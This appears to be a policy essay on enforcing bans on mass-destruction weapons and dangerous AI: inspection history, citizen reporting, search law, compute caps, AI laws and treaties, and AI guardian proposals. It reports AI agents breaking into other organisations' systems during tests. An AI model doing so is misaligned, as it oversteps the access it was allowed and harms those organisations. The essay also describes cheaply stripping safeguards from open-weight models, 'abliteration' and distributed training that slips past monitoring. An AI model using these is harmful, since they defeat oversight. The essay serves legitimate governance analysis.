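Outsiders have occasionally seized a leader by force. In December 1989 the United States invaded Panama with about 27,000 troops, partly to arrest its ruler, Manuel Noriega, on drug charges. Several hundred Panamanians and 23 American soldiers died. An American court convicted Noriega in 1992. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas that killed dozens of people, and flew him to New York to face similar charges. In both cases the world's strongest army attacked a much weaker country. Nobody could safely seize a leader this way in Moscow or Beijing.

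Short of that, a suspect can be arrested without pressure on any state if he has gone somewhere that will detain him, or if his own government wants to be rid of him. The government wants to be rid of the forty people in the hidden laboratory when they work for themselves. If a minister shelters them, it may want to be rid of them once the minister loses office, just as the Philippine government wanted to be rid of Duterte after his family fell out with Marcos. In all other cases, somebody has to make the government give the suspects up.

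Personal liability may add little when a government protects the people accused. If other countries have enough influence over a government to make it surrender forty scientists, they could usually use the same influence to make it close the laboratory, which matters more. Governments are sometimes more willing to give up people than policies. Serbia handed over Mladić in 2011 but still refused to recognise Kosovo's independence. By then, though, Mladić had been a fugitive for years and was no use to the government. A government that is still building the weapon needs its scientists, so outsiders who want to arrest them face the same resistance as they would if the law bound only the state.

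## How closely people must be watched for a weapons ban to hold

Police can enforce the law against murder without watching everyone, partly because they usually start work after someone has found a body. Inspectors enforcing a ban on weapons that could kill millions have to detect the preparations, because acting after an attack would be too late. This is true whether the law binds individuals or only governments, since someone has to discover a laboratory before anyone can press a government to close it or hand over its staff.

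How closely people must be watched depends mainly on what they would need to make the banned weapon. If forty people working in secret need a factory the size of a small town, inspectors can look for the factory. If ordinary laboratory equipment is enough, the best evidence may be what the forty and their neighbours know.

### Owning the dangerous plants

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report by historians, Barnard, Oppenheimer and three other consultants to the American State Department tried to design a system that would rarely need to watch people. They unanimously rejected their starting idea, which was to let each nation run its own atomic plants while inspectors checked that nobody made bombs.

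*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejects relying on inspection alone, mainly because atomic power and atomic bombs require the same steps for much of the way, so an inspector at a lawful plant has to work out what its owners intend. It cites an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check individuals of every rank as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, many technologists and probably students were working. The report's board of consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else. It also doubted that able people would want a job looking for bad faith.

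The board proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Nobody else could lawfully do this work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treats the opening of a uranium mine outside the Authority as a "red light" in itself, so an inspector who found one would not have to ask what the ore was for. Bernard Baruch included this idea in his plan a few months later.

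Under the scheme in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority would survey the world's ores and visit the smaller reactors it licensed, but the board foresaw no other large-scale inspection. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the government for access. A government hiding a laboratory could refuse. The Authority would also do its own research, even on atomic explosives, because inspectors cannot look for a process they don't know about.

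Leaving people alone required a world monopoly over an entire industry, which governments would not accept. Finkelstein (1962) noted in *Arms inspection* that the United States had long since given up the idea of international ownership. The International Atomic Energy Agency instead inspects plants that governments and companies own, which is close to the arrangement the board rejected. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings at the same site.

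The method also depends on a chokepoint. The board thought the whole effort, from mine to bomb, was too vast and involved too many unusual operations for anyone to hide. A group that grows a dangerous virus doesn't need a mine, and a world agency could hardly own every medical laboratory.

### What a search for things would miss

The engineer Seymour Melman led a team at Columbia University that tested how much inspectors could detect by examining materials, machines and factories. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) estimated the labour needed to secretly build 200 to 400 large missiles, enough to devastate any of the world's larger countries. At $2 million a missile and $5 an hour for labour, each missile would take 400,000 hours, or 200 years of one person's work. The whole force would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years.

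An effort that large leaves traces. Melman's experts thought fifteen monitoring stations could detect nuclear tests anywhere in the United States. Long-range missiles needed gyroscopes with parts accurate to millionths of an inch, which only a few factories could make. Melman's estimates add up to about 15,000 to 31,000 field inspectors for the United States, or roughly one for every 6,000 to 11,000 inhabitants. Most would have worked in factories, and few Americans would ever have met one.

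But the experts also found large gaps. A well-stocked radio shop sold the parts for a missile's electronics, and many rocket fuels were common chemicals. Looking for a buried missile from the air was like looking for a manhole cover from 50,000 feet. A biological weapons laboratory used much the same equipment as a medical one. Like Sohn, Melman worried about weapons hidden before the inspectors arrived. He asked three teams to devise ways of cheating, and one picked hiding weapons in advance as the method most likely to succeed.

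He also had a historical reason for doubt. In Palestine under British rule, the Jewish underground army ran arms workshops, some with a hundred or more workers. It hid one in a tannery that smelled too bad for inspecting officers to enter. Melman reported that the British found no more than 1 percent of the illegal arms, although they could search houses under curfew. He relied heavily on people who had worked for the underground, so the true share may be higher. Still, an experienced force searched a small country for years without stopping the production.

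### Asking people to report

Melman concluded that inspectors needed help from the public. Under what he called "inspection by the people", a disarmament treaty would require every citizen to report violations to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate would have time on radio and television to explain the treaty and describe suspicious signs, such as orders for unusually precise parts. It would protect informants and, if necessary, help them leave the country.

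Others had similar ideas at about the same time. In Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool credits Lewis Bohn with the phrase "psychological inspection". RAND's *Psychological inspection* describes the method as looking for violations "in people, not in places". The schemes differed mainly in how a frightened person would get a message out, as Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, explains:

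- Bohn suggested telephone offices throughout each country, so that callers could stay anonymous even if the government tapped the lines. He also suggested national laws that would make it a crime not to report.
- The physicist Leo Szilard wanted offices where an informant could walk in with his family, make a statement and receive asylum. He also proposed rewards.
- The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung asked scientists to design a small radio for every household, tuned to the international authority.
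- Melman preferred the post. The inspectorate would constantly mail test letters to itself from all over the country, and missing or opened letters would warn it that someone was interfering.

Portnoy thought that such a scheme needs enough people who know that a violation is taking place, are willing to report it, and have a safe channel for doing so. The authority must also be able to find out whether a report is true.

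He thought people's willingness to inform would be the hardest thing to secure. A hostile government could block a reward or keep an informant from leaving, and people who receive contradictory orders from two authorities tend to do nothing. He expected the best informants to be people who thought the treaty protected their own country. He agreed with Melman that mail would be an adequate way to report, since it intruded less on governments than asylum offices or radios.

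How many people would know about a violation depends on how strict the ban is. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each had well over a thousand missiles, so neither could secretly gain a decisive advantage without involving many thousands of people. Portnoy pointed out that if a treaty abolished all nuclear weapons, a small group might break it with three or four bombs in suitcases. A stricter ban therefore leaves inspectors with fewer potential informants, even though they need them more.

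The authority would also receive mistaken and malicious letters. If one adult in 10,000 sent a mistaken report each year, a country with 200 million adults would produce 20,000 a year. Portnoy took some comfort from the European Commission of Human Rights, which had received over 4,600 applications since 1953. It dismissed about 95 percent without asking the government for comments, and only about 18 cases reached the final stage. He suggested that a rival power first compare each report with its own intelligence, then ask for an explanation if the report looked serious. But he admitted that the rival might demand a visit that the other side regarded as spying. He wanted to use citizens' reports at first only to supplement other checks.

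### What people said they would do

In March 1958 polling organisations asked people in six countries about Melman's idea. William Evan, a Columbia sociologist, reported the results in Melman's book. The first question was whether respondents favoured a worldwide organisation that would inspect regularly to make sure no nation made nuclear bombs or missiles. The next was whether each person should have a duty to report secret attempts to make them. The last was whether respondents themselves would tell the organisation's local office if they knew "someone" in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

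| Country | People asked | Favoured inspection | Favoured a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Evan had expected support to fall as the questions became more personal. It did in most countries, but more Americans said they would report than wanted the organisation. From their comments, he concluded that many were thinking about obeying the law. Even among a group of American Legion members, whom he chose as likely nationalists, 59 percent said they would report.

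Portnoy noticed a serious flaw in the last question. Nobody knows how many people thought "someone" might include their own government. Reporting a criminal gang or a foreign agent is much easier than reporting the army, and Melman's scheme was mainly about governments. The samples were also uneven. Women made up only about a quarter of the Indian sample, and 43 percent of the Japanese sample had been to college. Among scientists and engineers, who are the most likely to recognise a violation, 84 percent said they would report one, but there were only 51 of them in all six countries.

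The poll did not cover the Soviet Union, although Nikita Khrushchev told a questioner in 1960 that he was ready to sign an agreement for popular reporting at any time. He risked nothing by saying this, and Melman doubted the method would work under the Soviet system.

People also risk nothing by saying they would report a violation. Melman therefore assumed that only half of those who said they were willing would act, but the true share may be much smaller. In 2012 the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange asked Dutch students to help recruit others for an experiment that sounded harmful, and gave them a chance to report it to an ethics committee. About 9 percent reported it, though doing so did not put them at risk of prison or endanger their careers. When the researchers described the situation to other students, nearly two thirds predicted that they would report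 it.

### The arithmetic of a secret

A scheme like Melman's can work even if very few people report. Suppose that *n* people know about a violation and that each independently reports it with probability *p*. The chance that one person stays silent is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one reports is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting, the result depends heavily on how many know:

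| People who know | Chance that at least one reports |
|---|---|
| 40 | 4% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 20,000 | almost certain |

The last row is roughly Melman's missile force, since 40,000 man-years over the two years he allowed means 20,000 people. The first row is the hidden laboratory of forty people. For an even chance that at least one of them reports it, each would need about a 1.7 percent chance of reporting, seventeen times the assumed 0.1 percent.

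The formula gives another reason to distrust the poll. If half the people who knew of a violation really reported it, as the British answers imply, a secret shared by ten people would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being kept. Yet governments have kept weapons secrets for years when far more people knew them.

### Compartments, fear and loyalty

One way to keep a large project secret is to tell few of its workers what it is for. The Manhattan Project did this, and Melman observed that many ordinary factories also keep their workers ignorant of the final product. If only 1 in 100 of the 20,000 missile workers understood the purpose of the work, the table's row for 200 people would apply. The inspectorate could raise the number who understand by teaching workers what to look for, as Melman and Portnoy both proposed.

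The formula also assumes that each person decides independently whether to report. In practice, the same secret police or patriotism may silence everybody at once. Suppose nobody would ever report in nine countries out of ten, while each person in the tenth would report with a probability of 1 in 100. The average is still 1 in 1,000. But a secret shared by 1,000 people has only about a 10 percent chance of being reported, instead of 63 percent, and involving more people hardly increases it.

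Germany after the First World War shows how loyalty can discourage people from reporting violations. The Versailles treaty strictly limited the country's army, but the government organised illegal rearmament. According to Melman's account, workers hid weapons in hollow walls and in freight wagons kept moving around the railways. Part of the population opposed the rearmament, but much of the public regarded helping the Allied inspectors as betrayal. The courts took the same view, and in 1931 they sentenced Carl von Ossietzky, the editor of a small weekly, to eighteen months in prison for publishing an article about the secret air force.

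Some Germans did speak out. In December 1926, after reports in the *Manchester Guardian*, the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann told parliament about the army's secret dealings with the Soviet Union. The government fell the next day, but the two armies went on working together until 1933. The Allies had the information and did not act on it, so more informants would have made little difference.

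The Soviet biological weapons programme was a harder test, because it broke a treaty that took effect in 1975. Ken Alibek, one of its former managers, said that more than 30,000 people worked for Biopreparat, the organisation that ran much of it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, was the first senior scientist to describe the programme to a Western government. If all 30,000 had known its purpose and each had had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would have been 95 percent. But many did not know, and those who did had good reason to be afraid. Pool had written in 1960 that Soviet citizens might help inspectors at least as readily as people in a free country, but only if there was no "vigorous terror".

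One person can expose a weapons programme that thousands of others have kept secret. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, photographed the underground plant where it made plutonium for bombs, and the *Sunday Times* published his account in October 1986. By then the centre had been running for more than twenty years. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and took him to Israel, where a court sentenced him to eighteen years in prison, more than eleven of which he spent in solitary confinement. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have forbidden its weapons, and it kept them after the disclosure.

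Vanunu had already left his job and the country when he talked to the newspaper. Szilard's asylum offices would have helped someone in his position if they could protect him. His punishment also showed others at Dimona what to expect, so one report may make the next less likely. This is another reason people's decisions are not independent.

### Searching homes and questioning people

A tip from an informant is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. Melman wanted inspectors to have unrestricted access to places and people, and left the legal problems to Louis Henkin's companion study on American law. Henkin (1960) returned to the subject in *Arms Inspection and the Constitution*. He did not think the Constitution ruled out serious arms inspection, but the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and American courts have since made that limit stricter.

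When Henkin wrote, a city could fine a homeowner for refusing to admit a health inspector who had no warrant. *Administrative Search (Update)* explains that the Supreme Court allowed this in *Frank v. Maryland* (1959) because it thought the Fourth Amendment mainly protected people from searches for evidence of crime. In 1967 the Court reversed this rule for homes, and in *See v. Seattle* it extended the same protection to business premises. Inspectors who are refused entry now normally need a warrant, but for routine inspections a judge can approve a reasonable plan covering a whole area, without evidence against a particular building.

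The Court has given inspectors more freedom in closely regulated trades. In 1972 it allowed them to enter a licensed gun dealer's premises without a warrant, partly because a dealer who accepts a licence knows that inspections come with it. Under a similar plan by the Acheson-Lilienthal board, anyone who leased material from the Authority would have agreed to visits. A world authority could therefore inspect licensed laboratories often while leaving private homes alone, unless it had evidence about a particular one.

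Critics of the Chemical Weapons Convention also questioned who may order a search. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* argues that international inspectors cannot start a search under American law, because nobody has appointed them as the Constitution requires, and that American officials must first review each request. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and a company might claim it if an inspector revealed a trade secret. Rotunda (2017) complains that some of the treaty's supporters answered such objections by attacking their opponents' motives. The objections deserve a better answer, but they mostly concern procedure. The American practice of seeking a warrant when a company refuses entry addresses much of the concern about searches.

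Personal liability makes some of this inspection harder. If the law binds only the state, an inspector can question a chemist about her work without threatening her with prison. If she can go to prison for that work, she may refuse to answer, because the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. A prosecutor can promise not to use her answers against her, but may then be unable to convict her. A search for evidence of her crime also needs a stronger justification than a routine visit. The inspectorate may therefore have to choose between learning what the forty are doing and punishing all of them. A sensible law would offer immunity to the first of them to talk.

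These limits favour a system that inspects licensed sites and relies on tips about the rest. If one of the forty writes a credible letter, a judge can authorise a search of that one building. If nobody writes and the work needs no unusual equipment, inspectors could find the laboratory only by searching or monitoring large numbers of people they have no particular reason to suspect. The Fourth Amendment exists largely to prevent such searches, and many governments have no comparable rule.

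## Who could break a ban on dangerous AI, and whom AI rules bind

Every nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, whereas a group that grows a dangerous virus can use ordinary medical equipment. Artificial intelligence is somewhere between the two and is becoming more like the virus. An AI model is a huge set of numbers called weights. A developer trains it by running data through specialised chips and adjusting the weights until the model does its tasks well. Training the most capable models takes a great many chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it.

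A ban might forbid training a model above some limit, running such a model, or removing the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Rules that bind only governments and companies are enough for acts that no one else can afford.

Building a more capable model than any in existence is still one of those acts. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, a leading developer, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending went to running models for customers, so training cost less than the total. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, needs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic was earning roughly $14 million per employee in May 2026 and had revenue in the tens of billions, which implies a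 staff of a few thousand.

Catching up in AI costs much less than being first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had cost more than $100 million to train. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of at least similar ability. It reported that the final training run had used 2,048 chips and cost about $5.6 million, not counting research and earlier experiments. It credited about 200 people with the work.

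Removing safeguards is even cheaper. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues used one chip and less than $200 to undo the safety training of a large model whose weights Meta had published.

| Breach | Money | Equipment | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model beyond the best existing ones | Billions of dollars | Very large data centres | Hundreds to thousands |
| Matching the best models of about two years earlier | Perhaps $10 million to $100 million | A few thousand chips | Perhaps 50 to 200 |
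| Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | One server, owned or rented | One |

These ranges are rough, and the number of people is the least certain. Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human* that AI increasingly contributes to its own improvement, which should reduce the number of people needed to break a ban. The forty people in the hidden laboratory could not build a record-breaking model unless a government or a very rich company paid for it, but they might manage to copy an older model if they had a wealthy backer.

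### Watching chips and data centres

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to measure how much computing developers use to train and run AI, and to set hard caps for each. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest circuits.

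A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer reports each chip's serial number and buyer to a regulator.
2. Owners of large numbers of chips register where they keep them, and inspectors visit to count them.
3. The chips keep records of their work. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that they save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, which inspectors could check against the owner's account of the training.
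4. The chips themselves refuse to exceed the cap. Aguirre compares this to the security features in modern phones.

The number of chips matters because it determines how long training takes. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in realistic use. A thousand of them, costing around $30 million, would take nine or ten months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which European law presumes a model is especially risky. A hundred would take about eight years.

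The approach resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal board's plan for uranium mines, though without international ownership. An unregistered data centre would be suspicious whatever its owner said it was for. Inspectors would deal with chip makers, data centres and power companies, so most people would never meet an inspector.

However, nobody kept such a register while companies were selling the millions of chips now in use. Sohn faced the same problem with bombs that governments had made before inspections began. Governments also struggle to control where chips go. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Even the low figure is several times the number of chips DeepSeek used.

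### How fast the cost falls

Suppose a capability costs C₀ today and its cost falls *r*-fold each year. After *t* years it costs C₀ divided by *r*ᵗ. Setting that equal to a lower cost, C₁, and taking logarithms gives the time until the capability costs C₁:

t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(r).

Falling from $100 million to $10,000 is a 10,000-fold drop, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.21. If *r* is 3, the fall takes 9.21/1.10, or about 8.4 years. If *r* is 13, it takes about 3.6 years.

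The best-known estimates of *r* measure the cost of running models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given quality of output fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites a study in which the price fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on a harder one. As of September 2026, Epoch estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year.

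These falling prices would help someone who already has a dangerous model, but they don't measure how fast training gets cheaper. Two older estimates together give that rate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.1 years, a 1.4-fold gain each year. Multiplying the two gives an *r* of about 4.

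| Assumption | *r* | Years from $100 million to $1 million | Years from $100 million to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips get cheaper but training methods stop improving | 1.4 | 14 | 27 |
| Slower progress in training | 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Chips and methods both improve at the estimated rates | 4 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Epoch's rate for running models, for comparison | 13 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The training estimate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues put the halving time between 5 and 14 months, so the fall to $10,000 could take about 4.6 to 10 years. Their data end in 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that many gains from better methods appear only in very large training runs, so a small group may benefit less than average.

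Most of the fall in cost comes from better training methods. If a ban froze chip technology but researchers kept improving these methods, the cost of the $100 million capability would still fall to $10,000 in about nine years. If the ban stopped the research but chips kept improving, the same fall would take 27 years. A ban that relies on watching chips therefore lasts much longer if it also restricts research. But research is harder to watch than a data centre, because it uses fewer chips and people can remember its results and take them elsewhere. The Acheson-Lilienthal board had wanted to avoid keeping track of scientists.

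If the price falls fourfold each year (*r* = 4), a capability that initially costs $1 billion instead of $100 million takes only 1.7 years longer to reach any given price.

The formula follows one fixed capability, but a capability that is dangerous in 2026 may be less dangerous in 2033 if defenders have better tools. That decline is plausible for hacking, where the same AI can find flaws and help repair them. It is less plausible for biological weapons, because people cannot install a patch against a new virus.

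### Downloadable models and scattered chips

When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay for the training. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. Larger open models, which need a server, trail by less. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that in December 2026 the best of them was about three months behind the best closed models.

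A ban on removing safeguards from open-weight AI models would have to bind individuals, since one person can do it at home. But it would achieve little, because the police would normally have no sign that anyone had broken the law. Binding the developer before release is more practical, because there is only one company to deal with and it can still change its decision to release the weights. Once thousands of people have copies, no government can recall them. Stolen copies can't be recalled either, so a law aimed at developers also needs rules on how they guard their weights.

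Developers can also train a model without a large data centre. In a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, and the sites then exchange and average their changes. Because the sites communicate so rarely, ordinary internet connections are fast enough. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model with ten billion weights on chips from 30 providers across three continents.

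That model took about 6 × 10²² operations to train, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. Splitting a much larger training run among small sites would take many more sites, and each extra provider might notice the run and report it. But a provider who rents out chips may not know what the chips are computing.

### Whom the rules bind

Governments have not agreed on a ban, but some rules already exist for companies that build advanced AI. The European Union's AI Act is a binding law. President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord, a set of promises, on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call that November (full text in Government.nl, 2026, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute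 (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025.

| | States | Companies | Researchers | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Appoint authorities to enforce much of the Act | Test the riskiest models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | No separate duties for employees | EU law protects people who report breaches |
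| **White House Accord** | No duties | "Robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" and a board committee | No duties | No provision among the accord's four steps |
| **Paris Call** | "Clarify responsibilities and accountability" for large-scale damage | Disclose known risks and install "fail-safe mechanisms" to shut models down | Help to build common evaluations; companies need "reporting lines that protect internal researchers" | Governments offer "secure and confidential channels" |
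| **MIRI draft** | Limit training, account for chips and admit inspectors | Obey the limits under national law | Stop research that their governments must prohibit | Governments protect people who report violations |

### Fining the company directly

The AI Act is the closest of these to Hamilton's design. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" and imposes the duties in the table. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and restrict its sale. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

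The Commission can fine a company itself, without asking a national government to punish it or waiting for the private lawsuits that direct effect depends on. If a company with assets in France refuses to pay, the French authorities check only that the Commission's decision is genuine, and French officers then collect the money under French procedure. The company can appeal to the EU's courts. The Commission has long used the same method in competition law. It fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024.

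The maximum fine is modest for the industry. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, it would be $1.5 billion, or about two weeks of Anthropic's recent spending on computing. Losing the European market would hurt more. But a company could train a dangerous model elsewhere and never offer it in Europe, and the Act exempts military uses, as Euratom does. A company's home government may also protect it. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American firms.

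The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the first case would concern incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was assessing the companies' answers to its questions and might open formal investigations that month.

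Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If that exemption applies here, the Commission has no power over the stage at which a ban on dangerous training would matter most.

The incidents are also a reason to bind companies as well as people. If no employee meant the agents to break into anything, a prosecutor would struggle to prove a crime that requires intent. A regulator can still order the company to secure its tests and fine it if it was negligent.

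### Promises without penalties

The White House Accord also deals with companies, but it has no penalties. It covers AI in general, since the "super intelligence" in its full title is Trump's preferred name for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Besides the measures in the table, each company is to set up an internal team to check that its controls work and that it fixes the problems it finds. The companies also agreed to stop their models from hacking other systems.

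Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Downs and colleagues would call such an agreement shallow, so the companies' compliance would reveal little about whether they would obey a rule that burdened them heavily. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

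In December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that control standards and board reviews are due in January. An auditor's report could be useful evidence for a later law or lawsuit, but the company chooses and pays the auditor.

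The Paris Call addresses more parties. In it, governments promise to protect whistleblowers from "legal or professional retaliation", which would remove one of the main reasons people with evidence stay silent. Unlike Melman's international inspectorate, the reporting channels belong to governments. They would help an employee of a reckless company but would be a poor choice for someone whose own government was running the laboratory.

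The signatories also recognise the danger of "abliteration", which removes safeguards by finding and deleting the pattern inside a model that makes it refuse requests. But they do not agree to restrict downloadable models, which they also value for research. Developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even full compliance would leave out much of the industry.

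### Draft treaties

MIRI's draft treaty would rely on national governments to implement its rules. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Each government would have to put any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a site that inspectors can monitor. It would also have to prohibit research that brings superhuman AI closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

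The draft relies on pressure against a government that refuses to comply, which can rise to sabotage or military attacks on that government's data centres. A government that shares MIRI's belief that superhuman AI could kill everyone could credibly threaten war over a breach, but one that doubts it would have no reason to fight, particularly against a nuclear power.

The United States and China, which would have to lead the coalition, have made only a small start. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump did not want to cooperate much with China because the United States was ahead.

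Aguirre relies more on private law. Developers of AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent would face "strict liability for harms", so they would have to pay for damage even if they had been careful. Less dangerous systems would be exempt. He wants national rules to begin at once and international agreements to follow. A large company with shareholders and insurers has good reason to fear such a claim, but forty people with few assets do not, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. His plan therefore depends on the caps built into the chips to restrain small groups.

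A ban on dangerous AI might eventually have to cover computers that small businesses and hobbyists own. MIRI's limit is 16 chips, and sixteen H100s fit in two servers and cost about half a million dollars. They would have to run continuously for about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so leaving them unmonitored seems safe. But if the ban on research failed and methods kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues found, after five years the same two servers could train an equally capable model in about ten days. Inspectors would then have to keep lowering the limit.

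## Whether an AI guardian would have to monitor persons

If the limit on unmonitored computers keeps falling, inspectors will eventually have more machines and people than they can check. Several writers have proposed giving this work to an AI guardian that would prevent war or other catastrophes. Nobody has built one, and the proposals differ widely in whom it would watch.

### What each guardian would watch

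An early version of the idea would not have watched ordinary people. In *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966), the Canadian engineer Douglas Parkhill described how the American armed forces were linking their command and information systems into one network. He thought the Soviet Union might have a similar network, and that the two countries might one day connect them under the United Nations to police arms agreements and direct peacekeeping troops. The information would have come from the two governments' own computers, so it might have revealed a missile launch but not a chemist working in a garage.

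The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a guardian to monitor much more. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) describes a system as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to surveillance online and in the physical world. It would control a huge number of robots and have links to homes, factories and self-driving cars. Among other tasks, it would prevent technologies that threatened its work and help abolish disease and scarcity. Within 200 years it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI, a delay Goertzel wanted so that people could learn how to build such an AI safely. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a guardian that would hold back the more intelligent AI for ever.

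Goertzel argued that technology lets people do increasing damage with less money and skill, and that government agencies are too slow to keep up. Alexey Turchin, who studies catastrophic risks, shared that worry but thought a superintelligent guardian would itself be too hard to control. His 2018 manuscript *Narrow AI Nanny* describes an "AI police" that would use narrow AI, meaning systems that do particular jobs well but lack general intelligence. It would look for people and companies doing forbidden AI research, and every research centre capable of such work would have to install its monitoring tools. Turchin based the idea on Palantir software that New Orleans used to identify potential criminals from their social connections so that police could watch them more closely.

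Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument for watching everyone. Bostrom supposes that five semi-skilled people could, in a year, make a biological agent that kills billions. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction and that no threat of punishment would deter them. Controlling materials would not help either if the ingredients were already everywhere. The remaining protection is to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack, which requires a state to watch all its citizens closely.

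Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI would interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass suspicious ones to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay, treats this as Bostrom's plan, but Bostrom says only that some technologies would give people a strong reason to build such a system. He does not judge whether that reason outweighs the dangers.

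His scheme resembles national implementation more than direct liability. Each state would watch its own people, and a global institution would compel any state that refused, even on privacy grounds. A law that bound only governments could therefore lead to the surveillance of every person on Earth.

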